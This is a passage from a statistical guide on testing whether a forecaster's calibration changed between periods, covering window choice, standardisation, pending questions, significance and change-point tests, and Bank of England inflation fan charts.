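Short windows give noisy estimates of coverage, while long ones blur changes in calibration. In the running example, suppose the eight misses were spread evenly over the first 20 forecasts. A window of 20 forecasts centred on the boundary would include ten from each side and have 80% coverage, the same uninformative figure as the pooled record.

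When coverage changes gradually, an analyst can calculate the trade-off. Suppose true coverage rises by one percentage point with each forecast, and the analyst estimates current coverage from the latest *m* forecasts. The window's average coverage lags behind current coverage by (*m* − 1)/2 points. The noise, measured by the standard error at 80% coverage, is √(0.16/*m*). The combined error in the table is the square root of the sum of the squared lag and the squared standard error.

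| Forecasts in window | Noise (points) | Lag (points) | Combined error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.9 | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| 15 | 10.3 | 7.0 | 12.5 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 14.5 | 16.2 |

The best window has 15 forecasts, and its typical error is still about 12 points. A window centred on *t* would avoid the lag if the change were steady, because forecasts before and after *t* would offset each other. However, the analyst would have to wait for the later outcomes.

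*Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) analyses the same trade-off for the windows that forecasters use to set their intervals. For changes that are smooth in a certain sense, the best window grows as *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the length of the record, and the coverage error shrinks as *T*^(−1/3). The example above follows the same rule. With eight times as many forecasts over the same stretch of time, the best window would contain four times as many forecasts, but the error would only halve.

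Rolling charts are also easy to over-interpret. Neighbouring windows of 15 forecasts have 14 in common, so one cluster of misses lowers many consecutive points, and ten low points in a row may provide little more evidence than one.

### What else changed between periods

Suppose coverage does differ between two periods. The forecaster may have changed, but so may the questions.

Periods may differ in horizon, the time between a forecast and its outcome. Using data from the forecasting sites Metaculus and PredictionBook, the blogger niplav found that forecasts made long before resolution were generally less accurate than those made shortly before it. But questions that resolved long after they were written generally received more accurate forecasts. Both can be true if people ask different kinds of questions about the distant future, such as ones with more obvious answers. A period with more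 long-range questions could therefore look better or worse than another for reasons unrelated to skill.

Changes in a platform's rules can affect the horizon too. Metaculus used to advise authors to close a question between half and two-thirds of the way from its opening to its resolution, and dropped this advice when it changed its scoring system. If authors followed the old advice, final forecasts from those years had longer horizons than final forecasts on questions that stay open until shortly before resolution.

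The mix of subjects in a period can also affect its calibration. Dillon examined 16 resolved numeric questions about AI and found that only two outcomes fell between the community's 25% and 75% quantiles, compared with the eight or so expected from calibrated forecasts. Both outcomes were for questions about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic in a given year, which Dillon considered easier to forecast because past trends are a good guide. A year with many such questions would probably have had better coverage, even with the same forecasters.

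Question difficulty is harder to measure, but for yes/no questions the forecasts provide a benchmark. If a stated probability *x* is correct, its expected Brier score is *x*(1 − *x*). Dillon calculated that the community's forecasts on 41 yes/no questions about AI developments would have averaged 0.2032 if perfectly calibrated, and their actual average was 0.2027. An analyst can make the same comparison for each period, but a match between the expected and actual scores doesn't prove that the forecasts were calibrated. On the same 41 questions, the median forecasts implied about 17.5 events, and only 11 happened. This barely affected the Brier score because a forecast near 50% gets almost the same score whether or not the event happens.

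Finally, different people may have been forecasting in each period. Dillon's data came from two parts of Metaculus, where the median number of predictions a quarter of the way through a question's life was 12 in one part and 39 in the other. With data on individuals, an analyst can restrict the comparison to people who forecast in both periods. According to a comment on *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, Metaculus provides such data to researchers who ask for it.

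### Holding the question mix fixed

Standardisation compares periods as if they had contained the same mix of questions. The invented record below has 100 forecasts in each period, all with 80% intervals.

| Horizon | First period: hits | Second period: hits |
|---|---|---|
| Under six months | 18 of 20 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Six months or more | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| All forecasts | 66 of 100 (66%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |

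Total coverage rose by 18 points, from well below the nominal level to slightly above it. To standardise it, the analyst takes four steps:

1. She divides the forecasts into groups, here by horizon, and calculates coverage for each group in each period.
2. She chooses one reference mix for both periods. The whole record contains 100 short-range and 100 long-range forecasts, so she gives each group a weight of one half.
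3. She applies these weights to each period's coverage figures. Both periods come to ½ × 90% + ½ × 60% = 75%.
4. She compares the standardised figures, and the gap has vanished.

The forecaster was equally good in both periods but answered more short-range questions in the second. Her miscalibration depended on the forecast horizon. Her short-range intervals were too wide, and her long-range intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place.

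Epidemiologists call this method direct standardisation. They often use it to compare groups of different ages. For example, *Cancer incidence in patients with ulcerative colitis* re-weighted cancer rates to the age and sex distribution of the Swedish population in 2023. In indirect standardisation, they instead calculate how many cases to expect if rates from elsewhere applied to the group. *Long-term outcomes of a pilot CT screening for lung cancer* multiplied the years of follow-up at each age and for each sex by the corresponding rates in the Italian population to get the expected number of cases, then divided the observed number by it. In the forecasting example, the first period's coverage rates imply 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.6 = 84 hits in the second period. The forecaster had 84, so the ratio of observed to expected hits is 1.

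Standardisation can add noise. In the second period, the 20 long-range forecasts get half the weight instead of a fifth, which raises the standard error of coverage from about 3.5 to 5.7 points. The groups also become small quickly. Two periods, three horizons and four subjects make 24 groups, so a record of 40 forecasts would average fewer than two per group. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with kernel weights that depend on how closely past circumstances resemble current ones. As the number of characteristics grows, few past cases are close on all of them. The paper suggests basing the weights on a few important characteristics selected in advance, which is sensible for standardisation too.

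Weighting doesn't help if a type of question appears in only one period. Suppose ten of the first 20 forecasts in the running example were long-range and included all eight misses, while the other 30 forecasts were short-range. Short-range coverage would be 100% in both periods, and nobody could tell whether long-range coverage had changed.

### Questions that have not resolved yet

Many questions about technology ask whether something will happen by a certain date. Such a question can resolve as "yes" as soon as the event happens, but it can resolve as "no" only at the deadline. If an analyst grades the record before then, the resolved questions will include events that happened early but not those still pending.

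Suppose a forecaster considers 100 possible events in January 2015 and another 100 in January 2020. She gives each event a 10% chance of happening in any year if it has not happened already, which makes 41% over five years, and these probabilities are correct. An analyst grades her five-year forecasts at the end of 2022. All the 2015 questions have resolved, and about 41 of the events happened. About 27 of the 2020 events have happened, and the other 73 are pending. If the analyst counts only resolved questions, the 2020 group contains 27 events, each forecast at 41%, and all of them happened. Her forecasts appear to have gone from well calibrated to far too low.

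Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a perfect forecaster with 100,000 events and checked its calibration at ten dates. The forecasts looked too low at every date except the last, when all the deadlines had passed. Lehmann then analysed 2,018 yes/no questions from Metaculus that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 had later deadlines, but including them raised the frequency of events at a given forecast probability by 1.47 percentage points. The distortion would be much larger in a record with mostly distant deadlines. It would also be worst for the most recent forecasts, so it could easily look like a change between periods.

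The direction of the bias depends on the wording. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Anyone who sees it among the resolved questions in 2025 can infer that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be inferred in this way.

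Both papers recommend including a question only if the analyst could have verified every possible answer by the grading date. This rule removes the bias but can discard a lot of data. In the example above, it would exclude all 100 forecasts from 2020.

### Comparing expected with observed events

There is a remedy that keeps the pending questions. The analyst calculates how many events the forecaster expected by the grading date and compares this with the number that happened. If *Fᵢ*(*g*) is the forecast probability that event *i* happens by the grading date *g*, then

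Expected number of events = Σ *Fᵢ*(*g*)

The sum includes every question, whether or not it has resolved. If a question's deadline came before *g*, the analyst uses the probability that the event would happen by the deadline and counts the event only if it did. Each of the 100 events from 2020 had a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, of happening within three years, so the expected number is 27.1, which agrees with the 27 observed.

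This requires a probability for the grading date, and many forecasters give one only for the deadline. The analyst can assume a constant yearly risk, under which a 41% chance over five years again implies about 27% over three. But if the forecaster expected most events near the end of the five years, this assumption makes the expected number too high. Lehmann prefers to ask forecasters for a full distribution over dates from the start.

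Medical researchers do similar calculations to check predictions of disease when some patients have been followed for longer than others. In *Risk Models for Breast Cancer and Their Validation*, Brentnall and Cuzick (2020) warn of several ways to get an expected number that is too low. One is to count each person's probability of disease only up to the time she falls ill. In their example, every baby in a sample will have died within 200 years, but adding up each baby's probability of dying by the age at which it actually died gives a total smaller than the number of babies. The same mistake with the events from 2020 would lower the expected number from 27.1 to 24.7, so a perfect forecaster would look about 10% too slow.

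To compare years within a record, the analyst can't simply group the events by when they happened. Every event that comes before the forecaster's median date is early and every event after it is late, so even a perfect forecaster would seem too slow at first and too fast later. She should instead compare observed and expected numbers year by year, counting only events that were still pending when the year began:

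Expected events in a year = Σ [*Fᵢ*(end) − *Fᵢ*(start)] / [1 − *Fᵢ*(start)]

Here "start" and "end" refer to the year. In the example, this gives 10 events in 2020, 9 in 2021 and 8.1 in 2022, which again add up to 27.1. Brentnall and Cuzick recommend a continuous version of this calculation.

Dillon's analysis shows how much the remedy can matter. Dillon looked at 41 Metaculus questions about when some AI development would happen, seven of which had resolved. Six of the seven events happened before the median forecast date, five of them before the 25% quantile. This looks like strong evidence that forecasters underestimated the speed of progress. Dillon then checked how many of the 41 events the community had expected to happen by that time.

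| Forecast probability of happening by the grading date | Questions | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

The 11 questions in the last three rows imply between 5.75 and 8.5 events, and four happened. Dillon concluded that forecasters had, if anything, been too confident that things would happen, though the sample was small. One of the events in the last row may also have happened without Metaculus resolving the question. Counting it would bring the total to five, which is still below the expected range. The 30 questions in the first row don't settle the matter, because their expected total could be anything from almost zero to 7.5. (Expert surveys of AI milestones, which a later section covers, raise the same problem when analysts grade them early.)

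A platform may also leave questions unresolved after their deadlines. The person who wrote many of the AI questions told Dillon that he intended to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but 18 months later he had not. The analyst has to look up the answers to overdue questions herself, or her sample will depend on which ones happened to be resolved.

### Rules for an honest split

Before she looks at the outcomes, an analyst should write down her choices, including which date she will use to assign forecasts to periods, the boundaries or window length, the groups for standardisation, and the grading date. If she already knows the record too well to choose impartially, calendar years are a reasonable default. If she chooses a boundary after seeing the data, she should say so, because the evidence then has to meet a higher standard, as a later section explains.

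She should also report every split she tried. In the running example, coverage rises to 100% when the record is split by forecast date but falls to 73% when it is split by outcome date, so an admirer or a critic of the forecaster could publish only the split that supports their view.

Percentages should always come with counts. A calibrated forecaster with 80% intervals has a 51% chance of three hits out of three, but only about a 1% chance of 20 out of 20, and both are 100% coverage. For each period, the analyst should also report how many questions are pending and how many were excluded. In the Manifold analysis, the author removed markets that lasted less than seven days or had fewer than three traders. Neither filter was especially strict, but together they removed around a third of all markets. If such a filter removed half of the markets in one year and a tenth in the next, the two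 years would not be comparable.

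## Testing periods fixed in advance

An analyst who fixes her periods without looking at the outcomes can use ordinary significance tests. Each test starts from a hypothesis, such as a true coverage of 80%, and gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis is true. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. Unless stated otherwise, the tests below assume that forecasts are independent of one another. (A later section deals with correlated forecasts, for which these p-values are usually too small.)

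### Each period against the nominal level

If 80% intervals are calibrated, the number of hits in a period of *n* forecasts follows a binomial distribution:

P(*h* hits) = [*n*! / (*h*! (*n* − *h*)!)] × 0.8^*h* × 0.2^(*n* − *h*)

In the running example, the first period has 12 hits in 20 forecasts. Adding up the probabilities of 0 to 12 hits gives a p-value of 0.032. The second period has 20 hits in 20, an outcome with probability 0.8²⁰, or 0.012. The pooled record has 32 hits in 40, exactly the expected number, so the same test detects no miscalibration.

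These p-values are one-sided, so they are appropriate only if the analyst decided beforehand to look for under-coverage in the first period and over-coverage in the second. Otherwise she needs a two-sided test, which also counts results in the other direction that are no more probable than the observed one. For the first period, this adds the probability of 20 hits and raises the p-value to 0.044. For the second, it adds the probability of 11 hits or fewer and raises the p-value to 0.022. Another convention is to double the one-sided values, which gives 0.064 and 0.023. The first period is significant at the 5% level under the first convention but not the second, so the analyst should also choose the convention in advance.

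### The periods against each other

Fisher's exact test compares the two periods without using the nominal level. It takes the total of eight misses as given and calculates how often they would split this unevenly by chance. There are 76,904,685 ways to place eight misses among 40 forecasts, and 125,970 of them put all eight in the first 20. The probability is 0.0016, and counting the opposite extreme (all eight in the second period) doubles it to about 0.003.

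A comparison between periods can disagree with tests of each period against 80%, as these invented records show.

| First period | Second period | Each against 80% (one-sided) | Fisher's test (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.032 and 0.012 | 0.003 |
| 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.032 and 0.032 | 1 |
| 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0.087 and 0.069 | 0.044 |
| 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0.032 and 0.087 | 1 |

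The forecaster in the second row was probably equally overconfident in both periods. In the third row, neither period's hit rate differs significantly from 80%, but the two rates differ significantly from each other. In the last row, one result is significant and the other is not. A common mistake is to conclude from this that the forecaster improved, although the periods differ by a single hit.

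Testing a given period against the nominal level helps determine whether to trust the forecaster's intervals in that period, but finding out whether her calibration changed requires comparing the periods.

Likelihood ratios connect the two approaches. For a period with *h* hits, *m* misses and coverage *c*, the statistic for a test against the nominal level *p* is

LR = 2[*h* ln(*c*/*p*) + *m* ln((1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*))]

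where a term with a count of zero is zero. It measures how much better the observed coverage fits the data than the nominal level does. In the running example, it is 4.19 for the first period and 8.93 for the second, or 13.11 in total. If both periods had a true coverage of 80%, the total would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the p-value is about 0.001. The total always equals the statistic for the pooled record plus a statistic for the difference between periods. Here the pooled statistic is zero, so the difference accounts for all of it.

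The chi-squared approximation can be poor in small samples. For the difference alone, it gives a p-value of 0.0003, about a tenth of the p-value from Fisher's exact test. The exact tests are safer with only 20 forecasts per period.

### Christoffersen's tests

Christoffersen proposed three likelihood-ratio tests for a sequence of hits and misses. His coverage test uses the LR formula above, with one degree of freedom. His independence test compares the miss rate after a hit with the miss rate after a miss. To run it, the analyst counts pairs of successive forecasts. Let *n*ₕₘ be the number of hits followed directly by a miss, and define *n*ₕₕ, *n*ₘₕ and *n*ₘₘ in the same way. The miss rates are

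*a* = *n*ₕₘ / (*n*ₕₕ + *n*ₕₘ) after a hit, and *b* = *n*ₘₘ / (*n*ₘₕ + *n*ₘₘ) after a miss

The log-likelihood of the sequence is

ℓ(*a*, *b*) = *n*ₕₕ ln(1 − *a*) + *n*ₕₘ ln *a* + *n*ₘₕ ln(1 − *b*) + *n*ₘₘ ln *b*

If *r* is the miss rate across all pairs, the independence statistic is

LR(independence) = 2[ℓ(*a*, *b*) − ℓ(*r*, *r*)]

also with one degree of freedom. The third test checks coverage and independence jointly. Its statistic is the sum of the other two, with two degrees of freedom. (The sum is exact if the coverage statistic leaves out the first forecast, which has no predecessor.)

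In the running example, the coverage statistic is zero, and the independence statistic depends on the order of the misses within the first period. The table assumes that the first forecast was a hit.

| Order of the eight misses | Misses directly after a miss | LR(independence) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread over the first 20 forecasts | 0 | 4.18 | 0.041 |
| Typical random order within the first 20 | 3 | 1.60 | 0.21 |
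| One unbroken run | 7 | 24.7 | below 0.000001 |

If the misses fell at random within the first period, about three of them would follow another miss, and the independence test would not be significant. Fisher's test gives 0.003 for the same record because it uses the boundary between the periods and not just neighbouring pairs. The 0.041 in the first row overstates the evidence that misses tend not to be adjacent, since eight misses placed at random among all 40 forecasts would have an 18% chance of including no adjacent pair. The chi-squared approximation fails here too. *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts* recasts such likelihood-ratio tests as Pearson chi-squared tests, which compare observed with expected counts, and incorporates exact p-values.

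The independence test can also miss patterns with a longer cycle. Suppose a forecaster makes a forecast every weekday for eight weeks and misses every Friday. Her coverage is 80% and her misses are perfectly predictable, but the independence test gives a p-value of 0.058 because it detects only that no miss immediately follows another. It also can't detect misses that depend on the subject or the forecast horizon, unless similar questions follow one another. Finally, the test can't distinguish the two opposite tilts described earlier, because the record of hits and misses doesn't include the direction of each miss.

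### PIT values by period

With full distributions, an analyst can test the PIT values of each period for uniformity. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap, *D*, between the cumulative share of PIT values and the straight line expected under calibration. For *n* forecasts, the result is significant at the 5% level if

*D* × (√*n* + 0.12 + 0.11/√*n*) > 1.36

The analyst has to measure the gap on both sides of each step in the cumulative share. Elder, Kapetanios and colleagues (2005), in the Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*, illustrate the test with five PIT values: 0.35, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95. Measuring only after each step, they find a maximum gap of 0.15 and report a p-value of 0.9995. But just below 0.35, the cumulative share is still zero, so the gap there is 0.35 and the p-value is about 0.5.

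The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is not very powerful in small samples. In the tilted period described earlier, where the PIT density is 2*u*, the true gap is at most 0.25. With 20 forecasts, the observed gap must reach 0.29 to be significant, so the test would often miss the tilt. Grob and colleagues add that the test's p-values are valid only if the analyst fixed the sample size in advance.

Berkowitz's test is usually more powerful. The analyst converts each PIT value *uₜ* into *xₜ* = Φ⁻¹(*uₜ*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A PIT of 0.5 becomes 0, and a PIT of 0.9 becomes 1.28. If the forecasts are calibrated, the *xₜ* follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. She then fits the model

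*xₜ* = μ + ρ*xₜ*₋₁ + ε*ₜ*, where ε*ₜ* has variance σ²

and uses a likelihood ratio to compare it with a calibrated version. Berkowitz's joint test requires μ = 0, ρ = 0 and σ² = 1. Elder and colleagues instead leave ρ free and require μ = 0 and σ² = 1 − ρ², because forecasts with overlapping horizons have correlated errors even when they are as good as possible. Mitchell and Hall (2005), in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*, point out that Berkowitz's test is equivalent to one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which an earlier section used to measure the cost of miscalibration.

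To compare periods directly, the analyst can regress the PIT values on a period indicator:

*uₜ* = *a* + *b* × *dₜ* + error

where *dₜ* is 0 in the first period and 1 in the second. The coefficient *b* is the change in the mean PIT, and calibrated forecasts have *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0. In the two-tilt example, the mean PIT falls from 0.67 to 0.33. With 20 forecasts per period, the difference would typically be about 4.5 standard errors, so the regression would almost always detect it.

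This regression can't detect a change in width, because a U-shaped and a hump-shaped histogram both have a mean of 0.5. To detect one, she can use the distance of each PIT value from 0.5 as the outcome. This distance averages 0.25 for calibrated forecasts, compared with 0.31 for the U and 0.19 for the hump in the earlier example.

### Recalibrating yes/no forecasts by period

For yes/no forecasts, the equivalent method is logistic recalibration with a separate intercept and slope for each period. Let *x* be the stated probability and *q* the actual probability of the event. The model for period *k* is

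ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)] = α*ₖ* + β*ₖ* ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]

Calibrated forecasts have intercept α*ₖ* = 0 and slope β*ₖ* = 1. If the slope is 1, a positive intercept means events happen more often than forecast. A slope below 1 means the stated probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%.

Suppose a forecaster gives 20 events a probability of 20% and another 20 events a probability of 80% in each of two periods.

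| | Events forecast at 20% | Events forecast at 80% | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 7 of 20 happened | 13 of 20 happened | 0 | 0.45 |
| Second period | 1 of 20 happened | 19 of 20 happened | 0 | 2.12 |
| Pooled record | 8 of 40 happened | 32 of 40 happened | 0 | 1 |

The pooled record is perfectly calibrated, although the forecaster was overconfident in the first period and too cautious in the second. To test whether the periods differ, the analyst fits one model with a common intercept and slope and another with a separate intercept and slope for each period, then doubles the difference in log-likelihood. The result is 12.4 with two degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.002.

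If the forecaster states 70% every time, as in an earlier example, the analyst can estimate an intercept for each period but no slopes. If every event in a period happens, the estimated intercept is infinite. When periods are short, it is often better to estimate one slope for all periods and let only the intercept vary.

### Several periods

As an earlier section showed, testing several periods makes a false alarm more likely. When ten periods of calibrated forecasts are each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 40%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. In the running example, the two-sided p-values of 0.044 and 0.022 become 0.087 and 0.043, so only the second period remains significant.

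Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms but rejects more often. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. Here the smaller p-value becomes 0.043 and the larger stays at 0.044, so both periods show significant miscalibration.

An analyst should correct for every test she planned, not just those she reports. If she compares every pair among five periods, she runs ten tests, or 20 if she checks both coverage and PIT uniformity for each pair. If she only wants to know whether calibration differed at all, she can run one joint test across the periods, which needs no such correction but doesn't identify which period was different.

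### The Bank of England's inflation fan charts

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets UK interest rates, published its inflation forecasts as fan charts. These show bands of probability that widen further into the future. The early charts were for RPIX inflation, which is retail price inflation excluding mortgage interest.

*An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties* (Wallis, 2004) examines 22 forecasts of inflation one year ahead, made between August 1997 and November 2002. The average error was only 0.01 percentage points, but Wallis noted that the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee had overestimated inflation early on and underestimated it later. He lists every forecast with its outcome and PIT value, so an analyst can test the periods separately. The midpoint is a reasonable boundary because it leaves the analyst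 no choice about where to split the forecasts, although anyone who has read Wallis's description knows roughly what to expect.

| Forecasts made | Number | Mean error (points) | Mean PIT | Inside central 50% | Below / above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 1997 to Feb 2000 | 11 | −0.18 | 0.41 | 7 | 4 / 0 |
| May 2000 to Nov 2002 | 11 | +0.20 | 0.62 | 8 | 0 / 3 |
| All | 22 | +0.01 | 0.51 | 15 | 4 / 3 |

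This is the two-tilt pattern in real data. Coverage was about the same in both halves, but every outcome outside the central 50% band fell below it in the first half and above it in the second. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value is 0.80 for the pooled record, and 0.30 and 0.20 for the two halves. The regression on period gives a p-value of 0.04, but the year-ahead forecasts overlap because they were made every quarter, and Wallis found a correlation of 0.53 between successive PIT values. Roughly adjusting for this correlation raises the p-value to about 0.2, so the change in bias could be due to chance.

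The fans were also too wide in both halves. After Berkowitz's transformation, calibrated PIT values should have a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation was 0.65 in the first half and 0.69 in the second. It was 0.73 in the pooled record because the opposite biases of the two halves spread the pooled values out, so the pooled figure understates the fans' excess width.

Wallis also examined 26 forecasts for the current quarter, made between August 1997 and November 2003. Their PIT values showed almost no correlation, so ordinary tests are more trustworthy here. The MPC suddenly widened these fans in November 2001, so the forecasts can be split at a date that doesn't depend on the outcomes. The central 50% band contained 8 of 17 outcomes before the change and 8 of 9 after it. The later proportion differs significantly from 50% (two-sided p = 0.04), but the difference between the periods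 is not significant (Fisher's p = 0.09). An analyst could reasonably conclude that the later fans were too wide, but the evidence that calibration changed is weaker.

### Why the verdicts differed

Wallis concluded that the MPC had substantially overstated uncertainty. The standard deviation of its year-ahead errors was 0.42 points, while its fan charts implied between 0.48 and 0.79.

Elder and colleagues, who worked at the Bank, were more favourable, judging that the fan charts had given a reasonably good guide to the risks. They tested RPIX inflation forecasts made between February 1998 and November 2003 at nine horizons, from the current quarter to two years ahead, and ran similar tests on growth forecasts. However, their figures also suggest that the inflation fan charts were too wide. The central 50% band contained 15 of 24 outcomes at one year ahead and 18 of 22 at two years.

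Their density tests did not reject calibration at the five shortest inflation horizons. Berkowitz's test rejected it at the four longest, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did so at two of those four. After a Bonferroni correction for nine horizons, only the Berkowitz test's rejections at the two longest horizons remain significant.

Clements (2004), in *Evaluating the Bank of England Density Forecasts of Inflation*, used PIT tests too, and also checked the probabilities of inflation falling in ranges that mattered for the MPC's remit. Grob and colleagues list Clements and Wallis among those who found systematic miscalibration, and contrast them with Elder and colleagues.

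Wallis used forecasts that assumed constant interest rates, while Elder and colleagues used forecasts that assumed rates would follow the path financial markets expected. But they disagreed mainly about what the evidence meant. Elder and colleagues argued that six years of overlapping forecasts were too few for firm conclusions. In their simulation of 20 unbiased but correlated errors, an ordinary t-test wrongly found bias 37% of the time. They also argued that a fan chart should include risks that happen not to materialise, so a calm period doesn't prove that the fans were too wide.

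This second argument is hard to test with a short record, but it can't justify fans of any width. Both the MPC and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, the other forecaster in Wallis's paper, set the width partly from past errors. Wallis thought they looked too far back, into periods when monetary policy was very different. For most of its forecasts, the Institute used errors going back to 1982. When it moved the starting date to 1994, the standard deviation of its year-ahead forecast fell from 1.67 to 0.71 points. The MPC started with errors from the previous ten years and then applied its own judgement. Fans based on past errors, like the adaptive intervals described earlier, tend to stay too wide for a while after volatility falls.

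Elder and colleagues' tests of growth forecasts show another way for errors to concentrate in one period. The MPC's short-range forecasts appeared too low, largely because statisticians later revised growth in 1999 and 2000 upwards. Once they accounted for these revisions, the evidence of bias in forecasts for the current quarter disappeared. An analyst who compares periods should therefore check whether the outcomes in one of them have since changed. (RPIX figures are not revised.)

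### Evaluations that include 2021 to 2023

UK inflation, by then measured by the consumer price index, reached 11.1% in late 2022. According to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), this was more than 8 percentage points above its forecasts from mid-2021. The Bank attributes about half of the error to later rises in energy prices and most of the rest to other global factors. Its medium-term inflation forecasts were also repeatedly too low after 2022, which these shocks do not fully explain.

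The episode led the Bank to commission a review by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, published as *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024). *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) reports his finding that the Bank's accuracy had deteriorated since the start of the pandemic, by an amount similar to that of other major central banks and outside forecasters. The Bank's own report reached a similar conclusion by comparing the Bank's forecasts with those of several statistical models, none of which would have outperformed the Bank over the past decade.

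Such comparisons help separate a forecaster's mistakes from the difficulty of the period, but they do not show that the forecasts were calibrated, since every forecaster may have been overconfident at once. These evaluations also concentrate on the central forecasts, while Clements, Wallis, and Elder and colleagues tested the stated probabilities. Future evaluations may have fewer probabilities to test, since Bernanke wanted the Bank to eliminate its fan charts and use scenarios more, according to City AM's *Bank of England commits to 'once in a generation' reform* (2024).

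Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) are more critical in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* They accept that unpredictable shocks explain some of the errors, but argue that the Bank was also slow to react. Its one-step-ahead errors were large, growing and in the same direction, and the paper shows that a forecaster could have used them to estimate the change in trend while inflation was still rising.

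## Finding a change whose date is unknown

An analyst who suspects that a forecaster's calibration changed, but does not know when, can test every possible date and find where calibration before and after differs most. But the largest of many test statistics tends to be large even if nothing changed, so she needs a higher critical value than for a date fixed in advance.

### The cost of searching

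Suppose the eight misses in the running example of 40 forecasts with 80% intervals were forecasts 2, 5, 7, 10, 12, 15, 17 and 20. At each boundary, the analyst can calculate the likelihood-ratio statistic for a difference in coverage between the forecasts before it and those after it. The table shows seven of the boundaries.

| Boundary after forecast | Misses before | Misses after | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
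| 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 34 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 30 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 6 of 15 | 2 of 25 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 13.1 |
| 25 | 8 of 25 | 0 of 15 | 8.7 |
| 30 | 8 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 5.2 |
| 34 | 8 of 34 | 0 of 6 | 2.9 |

For one boundary fixed in advance, the 5% critical value is 3.84. If coverage never changed, all ways of placing eight misses among 40 forecasts are equally likely. The statistic exceeds 3.84 at the midpoint in 4.4% of these arrangements, close to the intended 5%. But it exceeds 3.84 at one or more of the 29 boundaries between forecasts 6 and 34 in 41% of them, so an analyst who tried every boundary and reported the one with the largest statistic would wrongly report a change in about two out of five stable records.

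### The largest statistic over all dates

The standard remedy is to use the largest statistic as the test and compare it with a critical value that allows for the search. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives such values, correcting and refining a table he had published ten years earlier. The test has four steps:

1. The analyst decides which dates to search, usually leaving out the first and last 15% of the record.
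2. She calculates the statistic at every remaining boundary.
3. She compares the largest one with Andrews's critical value.
4. If it is significant, she takes the boundary that produced it as her estimate of the break date.

The analyst has to leave out dates near the start and end of the record because a period of two or three forecasts can easily look extreme by chance. The critical value rises with the number of dates she searches.

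| Dates searched | 5% critical value, one quantity | 5% critical value, two quantities | False alarms if she uses 3.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known date | 3.84 | 5.99 | 5% |
| Middle 30% | 6.97 | 9.80 | 23% |
| Middle 50% | 7.87 | 10.78 | 32% |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 | 43% |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 | 58% |

Coverage and mean PIT are each a single quantity. The column for two quantities applies to tests of, for example, both the intercept and the slope of a logistic recalibration. The last column is for one quantity in a long record.

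In the running example, the largest statistic is 13.1, which exceeds both 8.68 and the 1% critical value of 12.16. Andrews's values are approximations for long records, but they work well here because only 4.5% of the possible orders of eight misses produce a maximum above 8.68.

The estimated break date is much less certain than the existence of a break. Moving the boundary from forecast 20 to forecast 22 lowers the statistic only from 13.1 to 11.2, so a slightly later change would fit the data nearly as well.

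According to the manual for the statistics program Stata, tests based on the maximum have much less power than some alternatives, including one that averages the statistics over all dates. The average is the best choice for detecting a small change, but it does not show when the change happened.

### A permutation test for short records

With a short record, the analyst can avoid approximations by shuffling the data:

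1. She calculates the largest statistic over all the boundaries she wants to search.
2. She puts the hits and misses in a random order and repeats the whole search.
3. She does this many times, for example 9,999.
4. The p-value is the share of orders, including the original, whose largest statistic is at least as high as the original's.

The running example is small enough to count every order. A maximum of at least 13.1 occurs in 426,540 of about 77 million orders, which gives a p-value of 0.006. Fisher's exact test gave 0.003 for the same record with the boundary fixed in advance. Searching for the boundary therefore nearly doubled the p-value, but the evidence of a change is still strong.

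The same procedure works for PIT values. The analyst looks for a change in bias using the difference in mean PIT between the two sides, and for a change in width using the difference in average distance from 0.5. If she searches for both, she has to include both searches in every shuffle.

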